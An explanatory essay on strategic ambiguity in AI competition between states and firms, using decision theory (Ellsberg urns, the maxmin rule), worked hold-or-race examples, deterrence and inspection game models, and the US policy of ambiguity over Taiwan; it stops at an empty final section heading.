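# Strategic ambiguity about AI capabilities and intentions, and its effect on ambiguity-averse rivals

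## What strategic ambiguity is, and how a rival who plans for the worst reads it

Strategic ambiguity is a policy of deliberately leaving others unsure about one's capabilities, intentions or likely response. Governments have long practised it with nuclear weapons and alliances. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the states that host them, have similar reasons to keep rivals guessing. A government might not disclose how good its AI hacking tools are, a company might not disclose what its unreleased models can do, and neither might reveal how it would react if a competitor pulled ahead. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the AI company OpenAI, lists deterrence and a state's ability to understand its strategic surroundings among the functions of statecraft that AI can strengthen or threaten. Strategic ambiguity affects both,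 but there is dispute over whether it makes rivals careful or pushes those who plan for the worst into a race.

Historians coined the phrase "strategic ambiguity" for Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, according to CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank. Eisenhower kept his public statements vague on Taiwan, and on whether he would use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, to create doubt among his enemies. Deep Cuts, an arms-control research project, finds that the deterrence strategies of nearly all states combine deliberate obscurity with transparency, meaning detailed, accurate and verifiable information about arsenals and strategies. *Ambiguity in hybrid warfare* (Mumford, 2020) borrows John Baylis's distinction between uncertainty that a state creates on purpose to strengthen nuclear deterrence and uncertainty that bureaucratic quarrels or outside constraints produce unintentionally. Only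 the deliberate kind is a policy, but a rival may be unable to tell which kind it faces.

The effect of ambiguity on a rival depends on whether a state or firm is vague about its capabilities, its intentions or its threats. A hidden capability is one whose existence or extent the owner deliberately leaves unclear, such as an unreleased model that might be able to break into a power grid. An intention is unclear when a rival can't tell how the owner plans to use what it has. For example, a laboratory may announce a huge data centre without saying whether it will use the machines for medicine or to pursue military superiority quickly. A vague threat leaves unclear what would trigger a response, or what the response would be, as when a government warns of consequences if a foreign AI programme goes "too far" but doesn't define the term. Hidden capabilities and unclear intentions make a rival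 wonder what will happen to it if it does nothing, while a vague threat is meant to make it wonder what will happen if it acts.

### Secrecy, bluff and unknown odds

Secrecy and bluffing resemble vagueness but work differently. Rivals plan as though a perfectly kept secret did not exist, whereas vagueness affects them only if they know there is something to find out. A bluff is a definite but false claim, so it works only while the rival believes it. A vague statement commits the speaker to nothing that events could prove false, which makes it easy to keep up but hard to take back, even when the speaker is innocent and wants others to know it. Secrecy can also turn into vagueness when a partial leak about a secret programme leaves rivals guessing, whether or not anyone intended it.

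Strategic ambiguity is something a government or firm does, whereas decision theorists use "ambiguity" to describe what a person knows. They call a choice risky when the odds are known, as at a roulette table, and ambiguous when the probabilities themselves are unknown. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) defines ambiguity as a situation in which the decision maker cannot form a single probability distribution or does not trust any single estimate.

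Strategic ambiguity creates ambiguity for a rival only when the rival notices that information is missing and has no good record from which to estimate the odds of each possibility. If a navy sends out submarines on a random schedule and a rival has logged years of departures, the rival faces risk, because it can assign probabilities to where the submarines are today even though it doesn't know. Advanced AI offers few such records. There haven't been enough past AI races to count how often a silent competitor turned out to be developing AI as fast as it could.

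*Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass, 2013) adds deliberate ambiguity to game theory. In the classical theory, players conceal their moves by randomising with a device whose odds everyone can calculate, such as a die. Sass also lets them use an urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which people know only that between 30 and 50 are red. A player who draws from this urn to decide a move leaves the opponent with a range of probabilities and no basis for picking one. The player cannot see into the urn either, and so does not know which move will come out. This fits a president who has never settled whether a given provocation would be worth a war, and who may be as unsure of the answer as anyone abroad. It fits hidden AI capabilities less well, because a government usually knows more than its rivals about what its own systems can do, so the ambiguity falls mostly on the rivals.

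### Ellsberg's urn and the maxmin rule

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gave the standard demonstration that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and advised the government on nuclear deterrence. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person can bet on red or on black to win $100, and most people choose red. The same person can then bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and most people choose "black or yellow".

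Each choice looks sensible alone, but no set of probabilities fits both. Someone who prefers red to black, with the same prize at stake, must think red is more likely than black. The second pair of bets adds the yellow balls to both options, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think black is more likely than red. People are attracted to the bet with a known number of winning balls, which is 30 red balls in the first choice and 60 black or yellow ones in the second.

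Under the leading theory of rational choice at the time, by the statistician Leonard Savage, a consistent person acts as though they attach one definite probability to each event. Savage broke his own axioms when Ellsberg tried the bets on him. Ellsberg did not think people who broke the axioms were making a mistake. Some of his subjects deliberately took the more ambiguous bets, and he considered them just as reasonable as those who avoided them. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for options with known odds, is therefore common but not universal, and it would be rash to assume that any particular government or firm has it.

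A person who judges each bet by its lowest possible expected winnings will make the same choices as the majority. Suppose the person thinks there could be any number of black balls from 0 to 60. The corresponding range of probabilities is the person's prior set, meaning the estimates that a decision maker considers possible and cannot choose between. Expected winnings are $33.33 on red and $66.67 on "black or yellow", whatever the mix. They range from $0 to $66.67 on black, and from $33.33 to $100 on "red or yellow". Comparing the lowest figures, the person prefers red to black ($33.33 against $0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" ($66.67 against $33.33).

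This is the maxmin rule: judge each option by its expected value under the least favourable estimate in the prior set, then take the best. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic foundation in 1989. In their notation a decision maker ranks an option f by

J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P in C }

where u is the value of each outcome, P is a probability estimate and C is the prior set. The set is convex, which means that any blend of two estimates in it is also in it. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if by this rule. Under the condition they call uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either, since a mixture can act as a hedge. Under certainty-independence, blending two options with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking as it was.

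The rule judges each action by its worst estimate, which is a milder standard than its worst outcome. Every bet on Ellsberg's urn can pay nothing, so a person who considered only worst outcomes would be indifferent among all four. The rule is still severe, and Crespi and colleagues concede that worst-case reasoning may look paranoid, as though nature chose the facts to spite the player. They also note that when the range of possibilities widens, an action's worst-case payoff either falls or stays the same, which bears directly on vagueness.

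### To hold or to race

Suppose a rival is watching a secretive competitor. The rival can hold, which means developing AI at a careful pace, or race, which means going as fast as possible. It does not know whether the competitor is secretly racing; call the chance of that p. Holding is worth 10 − 30p to the rival, and racing is worth 4 − 9p. These payoffs are invented to show the logic, and they come from the following four outcomes.

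| | The other side holds | The other side secretly races |
|---|---|---|
| The rival holds | 10 | −20 |
| The rival races | 4 | −5 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for the rival, and holding while the other side races is by far the worst. The rival does better by holding whenever p is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

Now suppose the other side's vagueness leaves the rival with a set of priors for p ranging from 0.05 to 0.45. The rival's choice depends on how it interprets that range and what it learns afterwards.

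| What the rival goes by | Value of holding | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of 0.05 to 0.45 | 2.5 | 1.75 | Hold |
| Worst case of 0.05 to 0.45 | −3.5 | −0.05 | Race |
| Worst case of 0.35 to 0.45 | −3.5 | −0.05 | Race |
| Worst case of 0.05 to 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 | Hold |
| Firm knowledge that p is 0.40 | −2 | 0.4 | Race |

A rival that goes by the midpoint holds, while one that follows the maxmin rule races, even if both have the same information and the same preference for mutual restraint. A less pessimistic rule can also lead a rival to race. Ellsberg proposed one in 1961 that averages an option's value under the person's best single estimate with its worst-case value, weighting the best estimate by the person's confidence in it. With a best estimate of 0.25, the rival races unless its confidence is above about 82 per cent.

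Both options get worse as p rises, so a maxmin rival judges both at the top of the range and ignores lower values. Suppose the other side discloses enough to narrow the range to between 0.35 and 0.45. This removes three quarters of the spread, but the maxmin rival still races. The more relaxed rival now races too, because the midpoint is now 0.40, which favours racing.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper that connects two models of choice under ambiguity, calls a choice objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every estimate in the prior set, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. Under the original range, racing is only subjectively rational, and an adviser who believed that p was 0.10 could still reasonably argue for holding. Under the narrower range, racing does better on every estimate, so it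 is also objectively rational and the adviser no longer has an argument for holding.

Lowering the top of the range below 2/7, say to 0.25, does bring restraint. So openness helps when it rules out the frightening possibilities, which it can honestly do only if they are false. If p is near 0.4, revealing it confirms the decision to race for a rival that plans for the worst, and gives a rival that had been going by the midpoint a reason to start. Ruling the possibilities out would take verification, meaning checks on a rival's claims that do not depend on trusting it. The example also simplifies by keeping p fixed while the rival decides, whereas equilibrium models let each side anticipate the other.

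### The security dilemma

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for the predicament of states that want restraint but arm anyway. In a passage that the political scientist Charles Glaser quotes in Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024), Herz wrote that states gather power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Jervis likewise wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe.

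The payoffs in the example are ranked as in a stag hunt, which Jervis analysed, following Rousseau. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter's first choice is for everyone to cooperate, but he will cooperate only if he expects the rest to. Jervis thought that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma most strongly. In the example, a side that holds while the other races is exploited and gets −20. If it lost only 8, holding would be worth 10 − 18p, which is 1.9 at the top of the original range for p, and the maxmin rival would hold even if it had learned nothing new about the other side.

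Jervis illustrated this with the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Anyone who believes that a lead in AI would be decisive and permanent is in the advocates' position, and will give great weight to even a small unexplained possibility that a rival is ahead.

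Scholars have long disagreed about whether governments reason like the maxmin rival. In his 1997 article *Dueling Realisms*, Brooks divided realists, who see world politics as a competition among self-reliant states, into two schools on this question. Neorealists hold that the mere possibility of conflict governs what states do, because war can destroy a state, nobody can be certain of another state's intentions (which may change), and a state can rely only on its own defences. Brooks answered that these facts may justify worst-case planning but do not compel it. A rational state that thinks attack unlikely may well give up some military readiness for economic growth, and the second school, which Brooks called postclassical, expects states to respond to probabilities in this way. He left open which assumption describes the world better.

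Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, takes the bleaker view that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Jervis cites a more mixed history. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and in the early years it gave up more for safety. Jervis thought that high demands for security can set off spirals of arming and hostility, and that low ones can leave a state too weakly armed and too ready to conciliate an aggressor. On that evidence, the maxmin rule describes some governments at some times, so a state that relies on vagueness is guessing which kind of rival it faces.

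The rival's aims matter as well as its fears. Glaser separates greedy states, for which the standard prescription is deterrence, from insecure ones, and thinks the main rivals of the United States are probably both. In the example, suppose a greedy rival values racing against a side that holds at 14 instead of 4, which is more than it values mutual restraint. Racing then beats holding at every value of p, so no disclosure, however reassuring, will restrain this rival unless something also lowers its payoff from racing.

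### Adding a vague threat

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening to punish it. With the original payoffs and p fixed at 0.45, the insecure rival would race if left alone. The other side now hints that it might sabotage the data centres of anyone who races, without saying what would count as racing or how likely a strike would be. A strike would lower the racer's payoff by 20, and the rival puts the probability of a strike, q, anywhere between 0 and 0.3.

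Racing is now worth −0.05 − 20q, where q is the chance of a strike, and holding is still worth −3.5. Racing is worth −3.05 at the midpoint of q (0.15), so a rival using that estimate races, but it is worth −6.05 in the worst case (0.3), so a rival that plans for the worst holds. The same pessimism led it to race when it was unsure of the other side's programme. Vague threats appeal to states because an ambiguity-averse rival acts as if the chance of a strike were 0.3, even if the true chance is 0.05.

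The threat also makes the rival more tolerant of unclear intentions. If the rival's worst estimate of q is 0.3, holding remains the better choice until its highest estimate of p passes 4/7, twice the old limit. But a government that hides how well its AI can break into foreign data centres also hides how advanced its AI is. If this secrecy pushes the rival's highest estimate of p above 4/7, the rival races despite the threat.

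So far, holding has been safe from sabotage. That safety depends on assurance, a credible promise not to attack or exploit a rival who shows restraint. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that deterrence requires such a promise as well as a credible threat. In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Reid Pauly used the strategist Thomas Schelling's example of "Stop or I'll shoot," which implies that the speaker will not shoot a person who stops. The promise does not require goodwill. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains that the threatening state does mean harm, and has to persuade its target that the harm depends on what the target does.

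If the rival fears the same strike whether it races or holds, the threat lowers the worst case of each option by 6, to −9.5 for holding and −6.05 for racing. The gap between them is unchanged, so the rival races again. Scholars differ on how often this problem arises. In the model of *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful because they secure a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them.

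*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes a more general problem, the "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable undermine its promise to spare those who comply. Pauly offers this as a reason threats fail so often. By different counts, American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time. A target may face several demands at once, so that yielding on one leaves the punishment for the others in place. It may also face several hostile states, any of which can strike alone, or worry that a concession will expose something new and invite further threats. Vagueness adds to these fears. If nobody has clearly stated the red line (the act that a state says, or implies, it will punish), a rival that intends not to cross it cannot be sure that it is complying.

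The promise need not be perfect because, as Pauly observes, every concession includes a bet that punishment will not follow. If the hold-or-race rival puts the worst-case probability of being struck for racing at 0.3, it will still hold as long as it puts the worst-case probability of being struck while holding below about 0.13.

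## Formal models of when vagueness restrains a rival and when it alarms one

Only the rival made a choice in the hold-or-race example, but game theorists let every player choose and look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the standard version, Nash equilibrium, players who randomise do so with known odds. Letting both sides choose matters for vagueness because a rival may learn something by considering why another government keeps quiet.

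### A superpower that keeps two countries guessing

In 2000 the economist Joseph Greenberg described a game in which a player can prevent a war by staying vague, but not by announcing any particular odds. Sass, who developed the theory of "Ellsberg games" with her supervisor Frank Riedel, recast Greenberg's game as one of them. In an Ellsberg game, players may choose their actions by drawing from urns whose exact odds are unknown.

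Two small countries, A and B, each choose peace or war. If either chooses war, a superpower punishes one of them and supports the other, but it cannot tell which of them started the war. A moves first, so if A starts a war, B's choice makes no difference. The table lists the payoffs to A, B and the superpower, in that order.

| What happens | Superpower punishes A | Superpower punishes B |
|---|---|---|
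| Both choose peace | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| A starts a war | 0, 9, 1 | 9, 0, 0 |
| A chooses peace, B starts a war | 3, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 1 |

Let r be the chance that the superpower would punish A. If B is peaceful, A can expect 9(1 − r) from starting a war and 4 from peace, so it keeps the peace only if r is at least 5/9. If A is peaceful, B can expect 9r from war, so it keeps the peace only if r is at most 4/9. No value of r meets both conditions, so whatever odds the superpower announces, at least one country has a reason to attack.

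In the game's only Nash equilibrium, A chooses peace or war with equal probability, B always chooses war, and the superpower punishes each with a probability of one half. War is therefore certain. The expected payoffs are 4.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 0.5 for the superpower, which would get 4 from peace.

If the superpower draws from an urn and everyone knows only that r lies between 0.4 and 0.6, A and B each judge war by its worst case under the maxmin rule. The worst case for A is the top of the range, where the superpower is most likely to punish A, and for B it is the bottom, where the superpower is most likely to punish B. Each therefore values war at 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 and prefers peace, which pays 4. Sass proves that both prefer peace for any range that starts below 4/9 and ends above 5/9, so a range only slightly wider than 11 percentage points can be enough.

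The result depends on how both countries reason. If either used the midpoint of 0.5, it would value war at 4.5 and attack. Sass also shows that every Nash equilibrium survives when players gain access to urns, so the warlike equilibrium remains possible, and the theory gives no reason to expect the peaceful one instead. She lists several other equilibrium concepts that allow the same peaceful outcome without any ambiguity. For example, if A and B are each convinced that they would be the one to suffer, both keep the peace, and because no war breaks out, neither discovers that they cannot both be right.

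Another difficulty is that the superpower must commit to a device whose odds it does not know. If it had privately decided to punish B, and A's spies found out, A could start a war and get a payoff of 9. Sass admits that choosing to know less about one's own conduct than one could may sound implausible, but defends it as an extension of the classical reason for randomising, which is that an opponent might discover any plan a player has already settled on. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, deny that randomising devices without definite probabilities exist, and they locate ambiguity in players' beliefs about one another. On their view, a superpower can't create ambiguity with an urn, though its rivals may still be unsure what it will do.

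### One audience or two

Greenberg's game has three players, and the third is important. The economist Sophie Bade, who also let players use ambiguous devices, found that under certain assumptions ambiguity produces no new outcomes in two-player games. The result depends on those assumptions, since Sass's own theory allows moves in one two-player game that no player would make in a Nash equilibrium.

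*The Value of Ambiguous Commitment with Multiple Followers* (Rabanus, Collina and Roth, 2026) models a leader who commits to a policy and followers who then respond to it. An ordinary commitment is one set of odds over the leader's moves, while an ambiguous one is a range of such odds, to which each follower applies the maxmin rule. The paper proves that with a single follower, the best ordinary commitment serves the leader at least as well as any ambiguous one.

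This is because a follower who guards against a whole range of estimates makes a choice that is also a best reply to one estimate in that range, and the leader could have announced that estimate instead. In the earlier example of a vague sabotage threat, the rival acted as if the chance of a strike were 0.3, so a state that could credibly announce a 0.3 chance would have deterred it equally well. But the theorem assumes that the leader can make such an announcement credible, and governments can seldom prove that they would carry out a threat three times in ten. Vagueness may therefore still be useful against a single rival, as a substitute for a commitment that nobody would believe.

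The result changes when there are two followers. In what Rabanus and colleagues call a farm control game, each follower can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble. The first follower's gamble is worth 4 if the leader makes one move and nothing if it makes the other. For the second follower, these values are reversed. The leader loses whatever the followers win. The leader is like an inspector who can visit only one of two farms, so a farmer can cheat without being caught when the inspector is at the other farm.

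If the inspector announces even odds, each gamble is worth 2, both farmers cheat, and the inspector loses 4. No other odds reduce the loss, because whatever deters one farmer encourages the other. If the farmers know nothing about the odds and plan for the worst, both take the safe option and the inspector loses only 2. If the prize for undetected cheating rises from 4 to 400, the loss under the best announced odds rises to 400, while the loss under complete ambiguity is still 2. Rabanus and colleagues prove in general that the advantage of ambiguity over ordinary commitment has no upper limit. They also show that calculating the best range to announce is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known, even when the number of followers is fixed. A government has little chance of calibrating its vagueness this precisely.

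### Refusing inspection instead of arming

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models hidden capability rather than the vague threats made by the superpower and the inspector. A small power may or may not have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse to let anyone check. The players are ordinary Bayesians, who hold definite probabilities and update them correctly on new evidence. What the paper calls ambiguity is therefore risk in the sense used here, and none of its results depends on ambiguity aversion.

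The game begins with a big power that everyone knows to be armed and a small power that is not. Each side privately learns its own type. The big power may then send a message, which is free to send and not binding. Next, the small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and privately learns the result. It then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

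The big power is one of three types. A dove gains nothing from attacking even an unarmed country, a hawk wants to attack whether or not the country is armed, and an opportunist attacks only if it believes the country is probably unarmed. The small power is usually normal, but there is a small chance that it is what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy". A crazy type is still rational, but it values weapons more than a normal government does. It is also more dangerous to leave armed because it might, for instance, share its weapons with terrorists.

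According to an argument economists call unravelling, refusing inspection should reveal weakness. Suppose a country may have ten missiles, five or none, and can prove what it has. A country with ten will show them to deter attack. Silence then implies five or none, so a country with five is better off showing them too, and only a country with none stays silent. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory that withholds its test results has poor ones. Baliga and Sjöström trace the argument to a 1981 paper by Sanford Grossman.

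Baliga and Sjöström also compare their work with Joel Sobel's 1992 model of strategic ambiguity, in which each country's military strength is fixed. In Sobel's model, weak countries benefit from doubt about strength because a potential attacker cannot tell them from strong ones, and strong countries dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the weak country chooses whether to arm, so doubt can change how many weapons exist as well as who attacks whom.

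Unravelling fails in their model because the small power has two secrets, whether it has weapons and whether it is crazy, and inspectors can establish only the first. If an armed country volunteers for inspection when nobody expects it to, the big power may conclude that it is the crazy type, which has more to gain from showing its weapons, and attack. An unarmed country refuses inspection because opportunists would attack if it revealed this. The big power therefore can't tell from a refusal whether the country is armed.

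Without any messages, the model has two equilibria. Under full disclosure, the big power always learns the truth, and both types of small power invest in weapons, since a country known to be unarmed is a target for opportunists as well as hawks. Under full ambiguity, there are no inspections, and doubt gives even an unarmed country some protection. If weapons are expensive enough, the normal type then invests only some of the time, because refusing inspection partly substitutes for arming.

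Some invented numbers illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose the big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5 if the small power is unarmed, and is 6 lower if it is armed. The big power loses 2 by leaving a normal small power armed and 12 by leaving a crazy one armed, and one small power in ten is crazy. Half of all big powers are then doves, 30 per cent are opportunists and 20 per cent are hawks. The small power loses 10.5 if it is attacked while unarmed and 0.5 if it is attacked while armed. It loses 2.25 by running a weapons programme, which succeeds half the time.

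| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal small power invests | 100% | 44% |
| Chance that the small power ends up armed | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that the big power attacks | 35% | 45% |
| Chance of an attack on an armed country | 10% | 11% |

In this example, ambiguity halves the chance of proliferation but makes an attack more likely. It deters only the opportunists whose benefit from attacking is below 0.5. The rest attack, and about 6 per cent of the time the small power turns out to be armed and the attack is a mistake that an inspection would have prevented. Every type of big power still prefers full ambiguity. So does the normal small power, whose average loss falls from about 4.9 to 4.7, because it gains more from the attacks that ambiguity deters than it loses from the mistaken ones. Baliga and Sjöström show that with other numbers the mistakes can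 leave the small power worse off. Their claim that ambiguity can benefit everyone is about payoffs, and it can hold even when war becomes more likely, as it does here.

Whether the substitution happens depends on the cost of weapons. If the programme cost 1.5, the small power would certainly invest under either arrangement, so ambiguity would only hide the result and cause mistakes. If it cost more than about 2.4, a normal small power need not arm even under inspection, and the big power would gain nothing from tolerating secrecy. Every type of big power gains from ambiguity only when the cost is between about 2.1 and 2.4.

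Baliga and Sjöström also find an equilibrium with selective inspections. The big power sends either a tough message, which demands inspection, or a conciliatory one. After a tough message, the small power always invests in weapons and reveals them if it gets them. After a conciliatory message, it is less likely to invest and refuses inspectors. The tough message comes from intermediate types, called opportunists, who need the information to decide whether to attack. Hawks and doves already know what they will do and would rather the small power stayed unarmed, so both send the conciliatory message. With a programme cost of 2, only opportunists whose gain from attacking lies between about 0.6 and 1.3 would insist on inspection. The equilibrium fails if hawks are too common relative to doves, because the small power then sees a conciliatory message as a possible prelude to attack and arms anyway.

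Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, doubt that ambiguity is often so beneficial. They point out that 190 countries have joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspection, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea remain outside. If ambiguity were an easy way to gain security, more governments would presumably choose it. This is limited evidence, since many members may never have wanted nuclear weapons. Their stronger objection is that a country protected by doubt alone has no need to arm, and once its enemies realize this, they conclude that it is unarmed. In the numerical example, deterrence works only because the small power actually ends up armed a quarter of the time.

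In Benson and Wen's models, a weapons programme always succeeds, and the big power can either attack or offer to pay for verified disarmament. Ambiguity is then best for everyone only under limited conditions, and in most cases inspections make peace and non-proliferation more likely. In one equilibrium under ambiguity, war is certain because both types of small power arm and the big power attacks. This happens when the big power expects to lose less by fighting an armed country than by leaving it armed or paying it to disarm. Benson and Wen also find that a big power is more willing to pay when inspectors can confirm what it is paying for, so ambiguity gives the small power no bargaining benefits that it couldn't get under inspection.

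How ambiguity aversion would change the big power's calculation depends on what the big power is unsure about. In the numerical example, suppose it knows that one in ten armed countries is crazy but doesn't know how likely this one is to be armed. Under the maxmin rule, it attacks only if its gain exceeds three times the highest chance of weapons it considers possible. If that chance rises from 0.25 to 0.8, the gain it requires rises from 0.75 to 2.4, so greater doubt about capability makes it less willing to attack.

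Doubt about intentions has the opposite effect. Fighting an armed country lowers the big power's payoff by an extra 6, whereas leaving weapons with a crazy government lowers it by 12. If the big power's worst-case estimate of the chance that an armed country is crazy exceeds 0.4, a greater chance of weapons becomes a reason to attack, and even some doves attack. A country that hides its weapons can therefore deter a pessimistic aggressor if its intentions look tolerable, but may provoke it if they don't.

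### When fear of an aggressive rival breeds aggression

Whether fear produces caution or aggression depends on the best reply to an aggressive opponent. Actions are strategic complements when more aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes when it makes aggression less attractive. Eichberger and colleagues show with two models of business competition that pessimism makes players more aggressive when actions are complements and less aggressive when they are substitutes. Their players give weight to both their best estimate of what an opponent will do and the worst outcome, much as in Ellsberg's 1961 rule, but optimists also give extra weight to the best outcome. Without any optimism, this is a version of the maxmin rule.

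In the first model, two firms choose how much to produce. If one produces more, the price falls and the other does best to produce less, so their actions are substitutes. In the second model, the firms choose prices. If one cuts its price, the other does best to cut too, so their actions are complements. Suppose unit costs are 0.3 and, in both models, each firm becomes equally pessimistic about its competitor, moving from complete confidence in its estimate to placing a weight of 0.3 on the worst case. In the quantity example, each firm's output falls from 0.23 to 0.19, so the firms compete less aggressively. In the pricing example, each firm's price falls from 0.87 to 0.82, so they compete more aggressively.

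The hold-or-race example was a game of complements, but changing two payoffs turns it into a game of substitutes. Racing against a side that holds is now worth 14, and mutual racing is worth −30, which is worse than the −20 for holding while the other side races. If the chance that the other side is racing lies between 0.05 and 0.45, a rival that goes by the midpoint now races and one that follows the maxmin rule holds, the reverse of their earlier choices. A government will therefore respond to a competitor's secrecy by speeding up if it thinks losing an AI race would be the worst possible outcome, and by slowing down if it thinks an all-out race would be even worse, perhaps because of accidents or war.

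With complements, fear can also build on itself among players who do not plan for the worst. Baliga and Sjöström studied this in a 2004 model in which each side can be aggressive and feels threatened by the other, and private information about preferences can set off an arms race. Suppose, in the original hold-or-race example, that each government also has a private liking for racing, which all governments know is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 6.25. Only the 4 per cent whose liking exceeds 6 would race against a rival that was sure to hold. But a 4 per cent chance of facing one of them makes racing the better choice for any government whose liking exceeds 5.16, which raises the share that race to 17 per cent. The higher risk leads more governments to race, and the share rises to 63 per cent. At the next step everyone races, although 96 per cent would have preferred mutual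 restraint.

Openness about intentions could stop this process at the first step, if the 96 per cent could show what they were. Eichberger and colleagues use a model of peace-making to show that ambiguity aversion makes matters worse. Two parties to a conflict each choose how much effort to put into ending it. Full effort by both brings peace, which adds 1 to each party's payoff, while partial efforts bring much less. Suppose that making a full effort subtracts 0.5 from a party's own payoff, and that full effort by one side alone adds 0.1 to both payoffs. With complete confidence, there are two pure equilibria, one in which both parties make a full effort and one in which neither makes any.

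Now suppose one party's best estimate is that the other will certainly make a full effort, but it gives weight g to the worst case, in which the other does nothing. Full effort is then worth 0.5 − 0.9g to it, and doing nothing is worth 0.1 − 0.1g. Once g exceeds one half, it gives up, even though it still considers full cooperation by far the most likely outcome. Eichberger and colleagues prove that with enough pessimism the only equilibrium is failure, and with enough optimism it is success. This may explain why vague language sometimes helps a peace process. Optimists can find hope in it, but pessimists can read the same words as a reason for distrust. Eichberger and colleagues quote Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister, who credited ambiguity about issues such as the ceasefire and the decommissioning of weapons with bringing the conflict in Northern Ireland close to its end.

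With substitutes, pessimism can make a threat effective even when nobody means to carry it out. Eichberger and colleagues consider a firm deciding whether to enter a market dominated by an established firm. If the newcomer enters and the established firm tolerates it, each earns d. If the established firm starts a price war, each loses L. Because the established firm would lose too, its threat of a price war is not credible, and in the standard analysis the newcomer enters. A pessimistic newcomer stays out if its confidence that it will be tolerated is no higher than L/(d + L). If a price war would cost three times what peaceful entry would earn, the newcomer stays out unless its confidence exceeds 75 per cent.

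A vague threat to retaliate against a rival's AI programme could work in the same way, even with no plan behind it, as long as the rival is unsure and has a great deal to lose. Eichberger and colleagues suspect that the effect weakens with experience, as repeated tolerance makes the newcomer more confident. If so, rivals would gradually learn to ignore vague threats that a government never acts on.

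They also warn that the results for substitutes are less general than those for complements. If both sides grow equally pessimistic, both may retreat, as the two producers did. If only one does, its retreat encourages the other to be bolder, so the overall effect depends on which side changes more. The political scientists Adam Stulberg and Mikhail Troitskiy make a similar argument about nuclear standoffs between Russia and the West in a talk announced as Russia Matters' *Strategic Ambiguity as a Safety Valve* (2026). In their view, ambiguity and misperception sometimes stabilise a confrontation, depending on whether each side practises brinkmanship or looks for chances to inflict losses on the other.

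### Opposite worst cases over Taiwan

American policy towards Taiwan also has two audiences, Beijing and Taipei. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes the aim as "dual deterrence", which depends on keeping both unsure whether the United States would intervene in a war. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* (Stanca and Porcellacchia, 2023) models a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller actor from another great power. Declaring neutrality would invite a Chinese attack, but promising protection would create moral hazard, because Taiwan would count on American help and do less to defend itself, for example by spending less on its armed forces.

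They show that the strategy that deters most is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense. Each side plans for its own worst case, so China holds back as if the United States would certainly fight, while Taiwan arms as if it would certainly stay out. No announced odds could achieve both. If Washington declared a 50 per cent chance of intervention, China would discount the threat by half, and Taiwan would rely on American help to the same extent. As in Greenberg's game, the vagueness works because the two audiences fear opposite outcomes.

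This requires both of them to be pessimists. If China acted on its best estimate, or tended toward optimism, vagueness would deter it less than a firm American promise would. Benson notes in *Constructing International Security* that people have blamed ambiguous commitments for many wars. His most famous example is the crisis of July 1914, when the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give Russia and France firm guarantees. If Germany had followed the maxmin rule and thought British intervention was at all possible, it should have planned as though Britain would fight. Those who blame Grey's vagueness for the war assume that Germany's leaders did not reason this way.

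Stanca and Porcellacchia also find that, even if everyone is pessimistic, a great power does better with ambiguity only if it is sufficiently stronger than its competitor. Once China approaches American strength and can offer security guarantees, Taiwan has a reason to change sides if it expects to face an attack alone. The United States would then do better to promise protection outright, accepting weaker deterrence to keep Taiwan on its side. They argued in 2023 that this could explain why Washington was about to abandon strategic ambiguity towards Taiwan, and why great powers make more commitments as their strength becomes more equal, as they did to the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War.

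## What experiments and war games show about vague threats and unknown opponents

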